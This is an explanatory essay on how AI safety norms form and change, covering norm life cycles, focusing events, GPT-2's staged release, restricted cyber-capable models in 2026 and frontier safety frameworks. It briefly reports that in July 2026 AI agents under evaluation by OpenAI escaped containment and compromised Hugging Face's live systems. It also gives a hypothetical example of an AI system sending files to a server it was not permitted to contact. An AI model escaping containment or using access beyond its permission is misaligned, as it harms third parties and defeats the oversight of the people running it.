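# How AI safety norms form and change, before and after publicised incidents

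## What a safety norm is and how norms form

AI safety norms are shared expectations about how developers ought to build, test and release AI systems, and what they ought to disclose when something goes wrong. Some are only habits among engineers, while others have become company policies, technical standards or laws. Researchers, companies, campaigners, standards bodies and legislatures all help make these norms, and they often disagree over whether to write a rule before a danger causes harm or after an accident has revealed it. Political scientists and sociologists studied this disagreement before AI, in the laws of war, oil spills and spaceflight, and most of the vocabulary for describing it comes from their work.

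### Norms, standards and rules

A norm is a shared expectation in a group about what its members ought to do. This is close to the usual definition in political science. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The "ought" separates a norm from a mere regularity. If most engineers at a company drink coffee, that is only a regularity, because nobody thinks worse of the one who drinks tea. People disapprove of those who break a norm and praise those who follow it, although following a very old norm draws no reaction because nobody considers acting otherwise.

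Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish a norm from the behaviour it is meant to govern, so a breach does not prove that no norm exists. Their example is the United States, which kept using land mines in South Korea and published explanations of why it had to. It would have had nothing to explain without an emerging norm against land mines. A developer that skips a customary safety test and then gives its reasons provides the same sort of evidence that a norm exists. Calling something a norm does not endorse it, since slaveholders thought slavery appropriate and the institution depended on that belief.

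A standard here means a written specification of how to do or test something, and it is binding only if a contract or law makes it so. A rule is a written requirement that someone is entitled to enforce. A company's own safety policy falls between a promise and a rule, because managers can enforce it on staff but outsiders usually cannot enforce it on the company.

Accident reporting shows how one expectation can pass through all of these forms. Suppose an engineer finds that an AI system under test has sent files to a server it had no permission to contact, and she warns people she knows at other companies. She does so because engineers in her circle expect it, and the only penalty for silence would be their lower opinion of her. The political scientist James Fearon, quoted by Finnemore and Sikkink, gave the general form of such norms as "Good people do (or do not do) X in situations A,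 B, C". A standards body might then specify what a report contains, such as the system's version, the time and a severity score. Her employer might require staff to file a report within a day or face discipline, and might drop that policy the following year. Finally, a legislature might require every developer to send the reports to an agency, and fine those that don't. The expectation becomes more precise and more forceful, but also narrower, because a statutory list of reportable events omits those its drafters did not foresee.

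Habits can also work against safety. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, before the 1979 accident, had got used to handling minor anomalies informally, without systematic reports. Treating each anomaly as a potential crisis would have been unworkable, but information that mattered for safety existed inside the plant and never reached anyone with the authority and knowledge to use it. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI developers copy aviation's anonymous, no-fault reporting system, which removes much of the personal risk of speaking up.

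### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the development of a successful norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. They argue that different people act at each stage, for different reasons. Their main examples are the campaign for women's suffrage and the laws of war.

Norms emerge through the work of norm entrepreneurs, people or organisations that try to persuade others to adopt a norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Through it he promoted the first Geneva Convention and the principle that armies should treat the wounded, and those who care for them, as neutrals. Commanders of the time regarded captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant had to displace an existing idea of proper conduct as well as promote a new one. Finnemore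 and Sikkink think new norms always compete with old ones. They name empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea as entrepreneurs' motives, but say many entrepreneurs act on a revised understanding of their own interests rather than against those interests.

At this stage, entrepreneurs work mainly by persuasion, and much of that involves choosing what to call things. Campaigners against female genital mutilation won few supporters while they called the practice "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision. They won many more once they described it as mutilation and as violence against women. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some build their own, as Dunant did. Others work inside one with other priorities, such as the World Bank, where economists resisted anti-poverty norms whose benefits they could not quantify. A safety researcher employed by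 an AI developer is in much the same position as a reformer at the Bank.

A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from the norm cascade, when adoption spreads quickly because others have already adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest two ways to identify this point. One is that tipping rarely occurs before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Twenty states, roughly that share, had accepted women's suffrage by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848. Some forty-eight countries followed in the next twenty years. Sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines in May 1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 behind the treaty that December.

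The other mark is which states adopt the norm. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A country that neither made nor used land mines added little by renouncing them, but France and Britain, which both produced them, may have added a great deal when they adopted the norm in mid-1997. Adoption does not have to be unanimous, and the cascade went ahead even though the United States refused to join.

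Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to tell in advance when one will, which limits the threshold's use for prediction. The figure of one third also comes from a population of dozens or hundreds of states, while only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a third of them would be one or two firms. The idea of a critical adopter applies better to AI, because a promise to hold back a dangerous product achieves little if the leading developer has not made it.

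During a cascade, norms spread through what Finnemore and Sikkink call socialisation rather than through persuasion. States that already follow the norm, along with international organisations and networks of campaigners, praise states that conform and criticise those that do not, sometimes adding material rewards and penalties. Governments conform because they want to belong among their peers, because their leaders want others to think well of them, and because they want legitimacy abroad, which helps their standing at home. After 1930, countries gave women the vote without facing any domestic campaign for it. Late adopters may therefore hold a norm with much less conviction than early ones, a difference that does not show up in a count of signatures.

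Written rules usually help a norm reach the tipping point by defining what counts as a violation and letting those who keep the norm coordinate their response to those who break it. But a norm can start to spread before it is codified. Women's suffrage had begun to cascade before any worldwide body wrote it down.

Internalisation comes at the end of a cascade, when people stop debating the norm. Few people now argue about whether military medics deserve protection, for example. People internalise norms largely through professional training, which teaches each new member of a profession to value some things over others, and otherwise through repetition. A fully internalised norm is powerful and hard to study, since nobody bothers to defend it.

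Many norms never reach a critical mass. Temperance did not, though much the same people campaigned for it as campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink report an explanation from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to injury is short. If that is right, a rule about an injury traceable to one product should spread faster than a rule about a future danger that is several causal steps away. The political scientist Richard Price doubts that a norm's content determines whether it spreads. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet they alone became the subject of such a prohibition.

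### Policy windows and focusing events

Legislatures sometimes ignore a proposal for years and then suddenly pass it, which a life cycle measured in decades does not explain. Part of the reason is that governments have too little attention and too few resources to address every problem, as Signé (2026) observes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. Only some problems therefore reach the agenda, and some of those never produce a policy.

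The standard account of how problems reach the government agenda comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied health and transport policy in the United States federal government for his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that run largely independently of one another. The problem stream contains conditions that people have come to regard as needing action. The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists draft, criticise and revise. The politics stream contains the public mood, changes of government and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is a short period in which the streams can join, when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress how brief these windows often are. Most close without major change.

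According to Kingdon, the solution often comes before the problem. In a passage included in the course notes *Garbage Can*, he observes that people generate and debate solutions out of self-interest, to keep a job or enlarge their unit, rather than in response to a particular problem. In another, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, he writes that successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They need to have solutions ready because attention fades faster than anyone can draft a workable law. When a detailed rule appears within weeks of an accident, somebody had probably written most of it earlier, perhaps with a different accident in mind, so the date of a law is poor evidence of when the idea arose.

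Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely for the push that brings a problem to notice, including crises, symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the term a definition that researchers could apply case by case in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or points to greater harm to come, and the public and policymakers learn of it at practically the same time. This timing matters politically because officials and industry have no head start in deciding how to describe what happened.

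Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that their political effects differ. The visible damage from the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill ended what Birkland describes as a fourteen-year logjam over federal oil-spill legislation, whereas Three Mile Island, with its intangible effects and an already polarised debate, had less concrete results. The oil-spill case fits Kingdon's picture well, since Congress had been arguing about the legislation since the 1970s. A companion article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), adds that most such events change which issues dominate a field, and that organised groups then try to expand or contain the issue.

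None of this guarantees a good rule. Birkland (2018) is cautious about the idea that a disaster clears away ambiguity and so speeds the adoption of policies for the "real" problem. People who have a proposal ready can use the event to argue for it, whether or not it would have prevented the event.

### How norms decay

A norm can also weaken without anyone repealing it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In a process she called the normalisation of deviance, people gradually come to accept breaches of a safety norm because earlier breaches did no visible harm.

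Barkett and colleagues retell the case of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers documented this openly, but each safe return counted as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. The night before Challenger's last launch, in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA in an emergency teleconference that the seals might fail in the cold, but they lost the argument. Under the pressure of a schedule that had already slipped several times, the burden of proof had shifted from showing that a flight was safe to showing that it was unsafe.

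Vaughan argues that the people who approved the launch were competent and believed it was safe, and that their organisation had given them reasons to believe so. Her account differs from the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers knowingly break a safety norm because they judge that breaking it will benefit them more than following it. The two accounts call for different remedies, because larger fines may deter managers who knowingly break norms but do little to deter people who think they are complying.

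Barkett and colleagues list four mechanisms that recur in the literature. Production pressure makes caution look like an obstacle. People take a run of successes as proof of safety. The division of labour keeps warnings away from those who could act on them, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. And outside overseers grow friendly with the organisations they oversee, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing before two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. They cite a systematic review of thirty-three studies, which found these dynamics in all five industries it covered: oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They argue that AI developers now show all four.

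They acknowledge that they chose organisations that had suffered famous disasters, because only those left the necessary records. The cases therefore show how drift works, but not how often it ends badly. The literature mostly leaves out organisations that drifted but corrected themselves or stayed lucky. Normalised deviance in a company is a reason for concern, but we cannot estimate from it how likely a catastrophe is.

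Safety norms can change without any change to the written rules, which makes them harder to study. Outsiders can compare versions of a safety policy when a company rewrites it, but the published policy stays the same when staff gradually come to classify an alarming test result as routine.

### Writing rules early or late

An advance rule is a norm, standard or rule that people write before the harm it is meant to prevent has occurred. An after-harm rule is one that they adopt in response to a harm. David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, gives the classic account of the choice between them. While a technology is young and easy to control, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time those effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".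 *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay on the UCLA Law Review's site, explains why. People and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct controls that people by then know how to design.

The first reason to write norms early is that rising cost. The second is that a proposal might pass only during the few weeks when one of Kingdon's windows is open, so it has to be drafted beforehand. Barkett and colleagues add a third reason, which is that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline, so waiting is also a choice of rule. Genus and Stirling, drawing on Collingridge, point out that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may come from a class of similar decisions, even when nobody has experience operating the new technology. For example, being able to switch off an AI system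 is useful even if nobody knows how it will fail.

The case for waiting is that early drafters must guess which harm will occur and may guess wrong. A rule aimed at the wrong risk uses up political attention and compliance budgets, and it may reassure people about a product that is dangerous in some other way. It can also become entrenched once firms have paid to comply with it and officials have built careers on enforcing it. Finnemore and Sikkink note that some scholars argue clear, specific norms are more likely to be effective than ambiguous, complex ones. They list this as a hypothesis for future testing and don't connect it to Collingridge, but if it is right, it adds a further difficulty, because early drafters seldom know enough to be specific. They can write a broad principle that is easy to endorse but impossible to enforce, or a precise requirement that may address the wrong risk.

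Besides the harm to victims, a problem with waiting for an accident is that people learn only about that accident. Birkland's caution applies to any rules they write afterwards.

Collingridge advised responding to the dilemma by keeping several technical options open, so that society does not come to depend on one, and by favouring decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected easily. The advice applies to rules as well as technologies. A capability threshold that a regulator must revisit each year is easier to correct than one fixed in statute. Reporting duties fit the advice particularly well because they require comparatively little foresight about what will go wrong and produce the knowledge whose absence created the dilemma.

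### Publicised events and four questions

News reports use "AI incident" for events that differ in ways that matter for rule-making. Strictly, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted bounds. When the system causes harm, there are victims, often a named product, and sometimes a court case that makes documents public.

A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not, and its meaning is much easier to dispute than an accident's. The eroded O-rings were near misses. The same erosion could be interpreted as a sign that NASA had almost lost a crew or that the design could tolerate some damage, and over the years the second interpretation prevailed.

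A demonstration or test result also differs, because the system may have done nothing outside the bounds its testers set. Researchers show what it can do, or would do, under conditions they chose, so sceptics can reply that the conditions were artificial. Such findings also tend to reach specialists well before legislators, which makes them weak focusing events by Birkland's definition. Still, a measurement can sometimes prompt governments to act, as the 1985 discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole did.

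An event can move from one category to another. In July 2026, a test became an incident when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers.

Four questions can be put to any such event and to the rule that people connect with it.

1. Did the text exist before the event? Dated drafts, failed bills and archived company policies can settle this. If the text was already there, the event supplied an opportunity. If not, it may have supplied the idea as well.
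2. Who wrote it, and who had opposed it? When a former opponent signs, the event has changed either its mind or its calculation of what resistance would cost. When a company drafts the rule that will bind it, it may have chosen requirements that it already met.
3. Does it address what failed? The way to find out is to set the text beside the cause that investigators established, and to ask whether the rule, had it been in force and obeyed, would have stopped the event or only made it known sooner.
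4. Did it hold when it became costly? A promise that costs nothing to keep reveals little about those who made it. The informative moment comes when keeping it means a late release, lost revenue or a lead surrendered to a rival. Some promises then end in a public revision. Others go the way of the O-ring criteria, with the wording intact and the practice changed.

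## Withholding a model before anyone is harmed: GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version, although the model had not harmed anyone. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and it could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. AI researchers usually shared their models and code freely. Shevlane, in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, compares a researcher's code to a biologist's lab notebook. OpenAI's caution competed with this established norm of openness, as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect of any new norm.

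OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter, before GPT-2 existed, that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) quotes that line to explain the decision to withhold the model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, adds that one of the people who helped make the decision, by then working at OpenAI, had been lead author on an earlier report about malicious uses of AI. But the charter did not specify which models to hold back, for how long, or what evidence would justify releasing them, so OpenAI had to work these things out in public.

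### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It had trained the model in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). The larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI released the smallest first.

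| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the final report |

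(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and many articles still use those figures.)

OpenAI's February announcement promised only to discuss the release strategy publicly again in six months. It contained no plan for a staged release, though in November OpenAI referred to its "original staged release plan". MIT Technology Review describes the staged release as a revision that OpenAI made in May, when it also began sharing the larger versions privately with outside researchers. Four institutions eventually signed up as partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied extremist uses, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection.

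At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article, let it write a continuation, and asked people whether they found the result credible. In August OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group found GPT-2's text credible, against 83 per cent for genuine articles. A person had picked the most readable samples, so the result measured GPT-2 working with a human editor. Kreps and McCain then automated the selection and scored credibility out of ten, combining clarity, accuracy and believability. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

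OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. That inference is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had itself made the 774-million-parameter version the baseline by releasing it in August, in the same post that called the earlier credibility results a reason for more caution. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version. If a developer compares each model only with the last one it released, every increase can look small even when the total increase is large.

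The detection results were also mixed. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that a simple classifier based on word frequencies identified text from the smallest model 88 per cent of the time, but text from the largest only 74 per cent, where guessing would score 50. When GPT-2 chose only among its forty most likely next words, instead of sampling without restriction, the scores rose to 97 and 93 per cent. By November OpenAI had a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output.

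That was still far below the 99.9 per cent or more that OpenAI had said in August a working system would probably need. If one post in a hundred is machine-written, a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both human and machine text would correctly flag 95 posts out of 10,000 and wrongly flag 495, so about five accusations in six would be false. Opponents could also make detection much harder by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it learned to produce consistent propaganda for each that was much harder to detect. Their one encouraging finding was that an existing detector almost never mislabelled human text, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would be grounds for suspicion.

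OpenAI also monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found no working tools for misuse. Some people discussed misuse, but most of them had little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring cannot detect what states and sophisticated criminal groups are doing, and they mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring therefore gave fairly good evidence about amateurs but almost none about the people best able to run a disinformation campaign.

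OpenAI released the full model in November. It cited the lack of observed misuse and the small credibility gain, and mentioned that other organisations had released larger models since August. Withholding GPT-2 protected very little by then, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give other developers a complete test case of staged release.

### Hype, closed science and easy copying

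Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, said academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively. Many thought GPT-2 was just a bigger version of an existing model and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract publicity. The media reaction, which IEEE Spectrum calls overblown, gave them some grounds for this view. Howard disagreed that GPT-2 was unremarkable. He argued that the hard step in technology is usually showing that something is possible, and said lay people he spoke to were stunned. But his argument also counts against withholding the model, because OpenAI had already shown what was possible by announcing it.

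The second complaint was that the policy hurt students and academics with the fewest resources while doing little to stop malicious groups. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, made this argument to VentureBeat. EFF, the digital rights organisation, objected that OpenAI had published only a bullet-point list of risks rather than a rigorous assessment, and called on it to give academics the full model. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, ran an essay urging OpenAI to open-source the model and then a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which rejected the assumption that access to AI is always good.

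The third objection was that anyone determined could copy the model. Howard estimated that renting enough processors to train it in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone prepared to wait ten months could buy the hardware for about $20,000. Either sum would be too much for a student but easily affordable for a foreign government planning to interfere in an election.

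OpenAI made only modest claims in reply. Its researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage told VentureBeat that they were not highly confident people would use the model more for good than for ill. In the February announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, and claimed only that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion. Solaiman and colleagues later accepted that staged release mainly affected unskilled and moderately skilled misusers.

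The disagreement was over how useful a delay of a few months would be. Howard compared it with computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details. He did not want releasing threats without warning to become the norm in AI. But he also thought the best defence against machine-written propaganda was for many people to have the same tools, and he ended by saying he did not know what OpenAI should do.

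### Two attempts to copy it

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size using free computing from Google, about 200 hours of work and several hundred euros of his own money. He announced that he would publish it on 1 July, wrote a long defence of the decision and asked readers to change his mind. Three OpenAI researchers talked to him for an hour without changing it, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, did persuade him. Leahy came to believe that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to get into the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before that happened.

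He withheld the model while standing by most of what he had written about GPT-2. He accepted the norm but did not think this was a good occasion for it. He gave up less by complying than he had expected, because the copy was poor. In his *Addendum* he reported a score of 109 on a word-prediction test where GPT-2 scored 8.6 and lower is better, and he doubted that his model was as dangerous as the smallest one OpenAI had released. He thought releasing it might still save somebody computing time but would undermine his message.

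Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, came to the opposite conclusion in August and published their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues describe making it with no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted code from a similar system called GROVER, also used Google's computers, and put the cost at about $50,000, the same figure Howard had given. Their model performed similarly to GPT-2 on most tests. They chose to publish because so many others could have made the same copy, and because such models were then the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

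The two Brown graduate students also tried several times to contact OpenAI's researchers, without success. OpenAI complained that it was largely unable to find out how replication efforts were going. Nobody publicly released a full-size model for about six months after the announcement. When the students were ready to release theirs, they and OpenAI had no established channel for agreeing on a later date. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading the students' substitute for OpenAI's unreleased training data nearly 500,000 times a month.

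### From one company's choice to a field's norm

For a few months, other developers followed OpenAI. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released GROVER in stages. The start-up AI21 published only a version of its text generator that matched the size of those already public, and Hugging Face kept some of its models private. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size model. This looked like the beginning of a norm cascade, although only a handful of groups were involved and they did not all agree on the reasons. The GROVER team thought that releasing large generators would help defenders.

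OpenAI took the question to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups. The two organisations hosted a discussion in March 2019 and began a joint project on publication norms in June. In 2021 the Partnership published six voluntary recommendations for researchers, research managers, and conferences and journals. For example, it asked managers to review a project's possible consequences early and to praise staff who identified harmful ones.

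Conferences could go further because researchers need them to publish their work. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future effects on society. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of the statements and found that they varied in how specific they were, how they expressed uncertainty and whether they described good or bad effects. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected all the statements and concluded that the requirement needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open deliberation.

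In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist that asked whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society, along with questions about limitations, code, data and research participants. The lessons Ashurst and colleagues drew suggest that the statement did not last because authors had little to gain from candour and no agreed idea of what a good statement contained. A checklist is easier to fill in and review, but also easier to satisfy without much thought.

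Neither version included a request to withhold anything. As the norm spread from OpenAI to the wider field, it changed from an expectation that a developer might delay a release to an expectation that authors would mention the risks. Far more people followed the second expectation because it was much easier to meet.

### APIs and open weights

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its next model, GPT-3, instead of releasing it in stages. Customers sent prompts through an application programming interface, or API, to a model that stayed on OpenAI's servers. Unlike staged release, this let OpenAI watch how people used the model, cut off those who abused it and earn money from the rest. Customers could also no longer copy the weights, the file of trained parameters. But the decision seemed at odds with the 2019 report, in which Solaiman and colleagues had called a public API for producing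 synthetic text at scale a substantial threat. They were concerned about a tool that made misuse easy for unskilled people, which OpenAI addressed by vetting and monitoring its users.

Other groups published their weights. Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 on principle, co-founded the volunteer collective EleutherAI in 2020, and from 2021 it released open models similar in design to GPT-3. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by offering only a hosted version, but somebody leaked the weights twelve days later. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 within weeks of its release to approved researchers, and that summer Meta published LLaMA's successor openly.

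Some releases were still staged. OpenAI showed its video generator, Sora, in February 2024 but limited it to testers and artists until December. Nobody had settled how long such periods should last or who should choose the early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them, since testers might keep quiet about unflattering results if they thought the developer would withdraw their access. In 2026 developers were still choosing the early users themselves.

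### Restricted models in 2026

The norm returned in 2026 for models good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It set no end date for the restriction and gave access to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. As evidence, it cited the thousands of serious vulnerabilities the model had already found, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

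OpenAI restricted some of a model's abilities rather than the whole model. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety framework, a threshold it had set in advance. Two days later it began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It said it would widen that access through a security programme called Daybreak but, like Anthropic, gave no date. Because ordinary customers could buy access to most of Astra's abilities almost at once, this restriction cost OpenAI less than withholding the whole model, as it later did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

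Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that access started with a very limited group of testers working on cyber defence. They joined through Google's Fairwind programme. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, the programme vets organisations, admits only approved teams and forbids them to share or resell access. Google's own staff were also using the model.

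The public evidence for restricting Argon came from Google. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* quotes Google's claim that the model can "autonomously find, validate, and patch critical software vulnerabilities". By Google's own figures, Argon scored 68 per cent on a test of fixing security flaws, tying for first place. Google said it would use the time to work on preventing cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and to improve its monitoring of the model. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary review of advanced models before release.

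The restriction lasted about two weeks. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* describes a worldwide release to developers, companies and paying subscribers, the groups Google had said would come next. Its examples of what Google had learned in the meantime mostly concern productivity, such as a rise of more than 35 per cent in code submitted by AI agents inside the company. Two weeks is long enough for defenders to fix some urgent flaws but short for studying misuse, since *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. Google gave up very little revenue, so the episode shows little about whether it would keep a model restricted for longer if a rival were already selling an equivalent.

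These restrictions can reasonably be seen as a continuation of OpenAI's approach to GPT-2 in 2019. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark signed the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. Both approaches also give a small group of outsiders early access while everyone else waits. But OpenAI's partners in 2019 were mostly academics who studied the model, whereas the 2026 partners use the newer models to repair their own software. OpenAI also had to guess how people might misuse GPT-2, while developers in 2026 could point to flaws that a model had found.

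That second approach is much closer to computer security's practice of warning those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI had borrowed from the same practice in 2019, when it called the GPT-2 decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", as Howard did when he warned against zero-day threats. Most likely, the 2026 restrictions grew out of this practice, as staged release did, and took some of their people and methods from staged release, but would probably have arisen without GPT-2. The restrictions also depend on defenders having something to repair. A few weeks' head start is useful for patching a vulnerability, but there is no patch for persuasive fake text, which worried OpenAI in 2019.

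## Company safety frameworks: thresholds set in advance

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it had not decided beforehand which abilities would justify holding a model back. Since 2023 the leading developers have tried to decide this before a model exists by publishing frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that tie stronger safeguards to defined levels of dangerous capability. These frameworks centre on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. Developers wrote the first frameworks before any AI system was known to have helped a novice build a biological weapon, so they had to guess at both the danger and the remedy, as one would expect from Collingridge's dilemma.

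### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic has the most experience with its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

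The company then has to find out whether a model can do this. It starts with quick tests of biological knowledge. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of them. After a pass, the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but it also cannot show that the risk is high, since a novice with correct instructions may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic supported a trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time the researchers finished.

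If the model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must apply a set of safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Filters screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and vetted users can apply for exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Other measures, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, protect the model's weights from theft.

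At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and don't need agreement from anyone outside the company. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required it to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, or else apply stronger safeguards. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model was below the threshold, though it had not established that the model was above it. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that nine months after the activation the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk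 was high. Before the Challenger launch at NASA, by contrast, engineers who objected had to show that launching was unsafe.

OpenAI took the same approach to hacking in August 2026. Its "Critical" level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it classed the model as Critical a few weeks later.

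### From one proposal to sixteen signatures

The idea came from ARC Evals, a small nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities and later renamed itself METR. It developed the proposal in 2023 with Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals published its general case for such policies a week later.

Karnofsky gives three aims for the frameworks. The first was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because they would be embarrassed to miss a public target. The second was to give legislators tested practices to copy, and the third was to build wider agreement about which AI abilities were dangerous. He says a voluntary halt to AI development was never a central aim, although many people at the time assumed it was.

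These norm entrepreneurs had an easier task than most because the commitments they promoted were conditional. Someone who doubts that a chatbot will ever help to build a weapon gives up nothing by promising safeguards in case one does. A company could sign in 2023 and not have to apply the safeguards until several years later, if ever. This helps explain why the norm spread so fast, but it also makes early signatures weak evidence of how much the signatories were willing to sacrifice.

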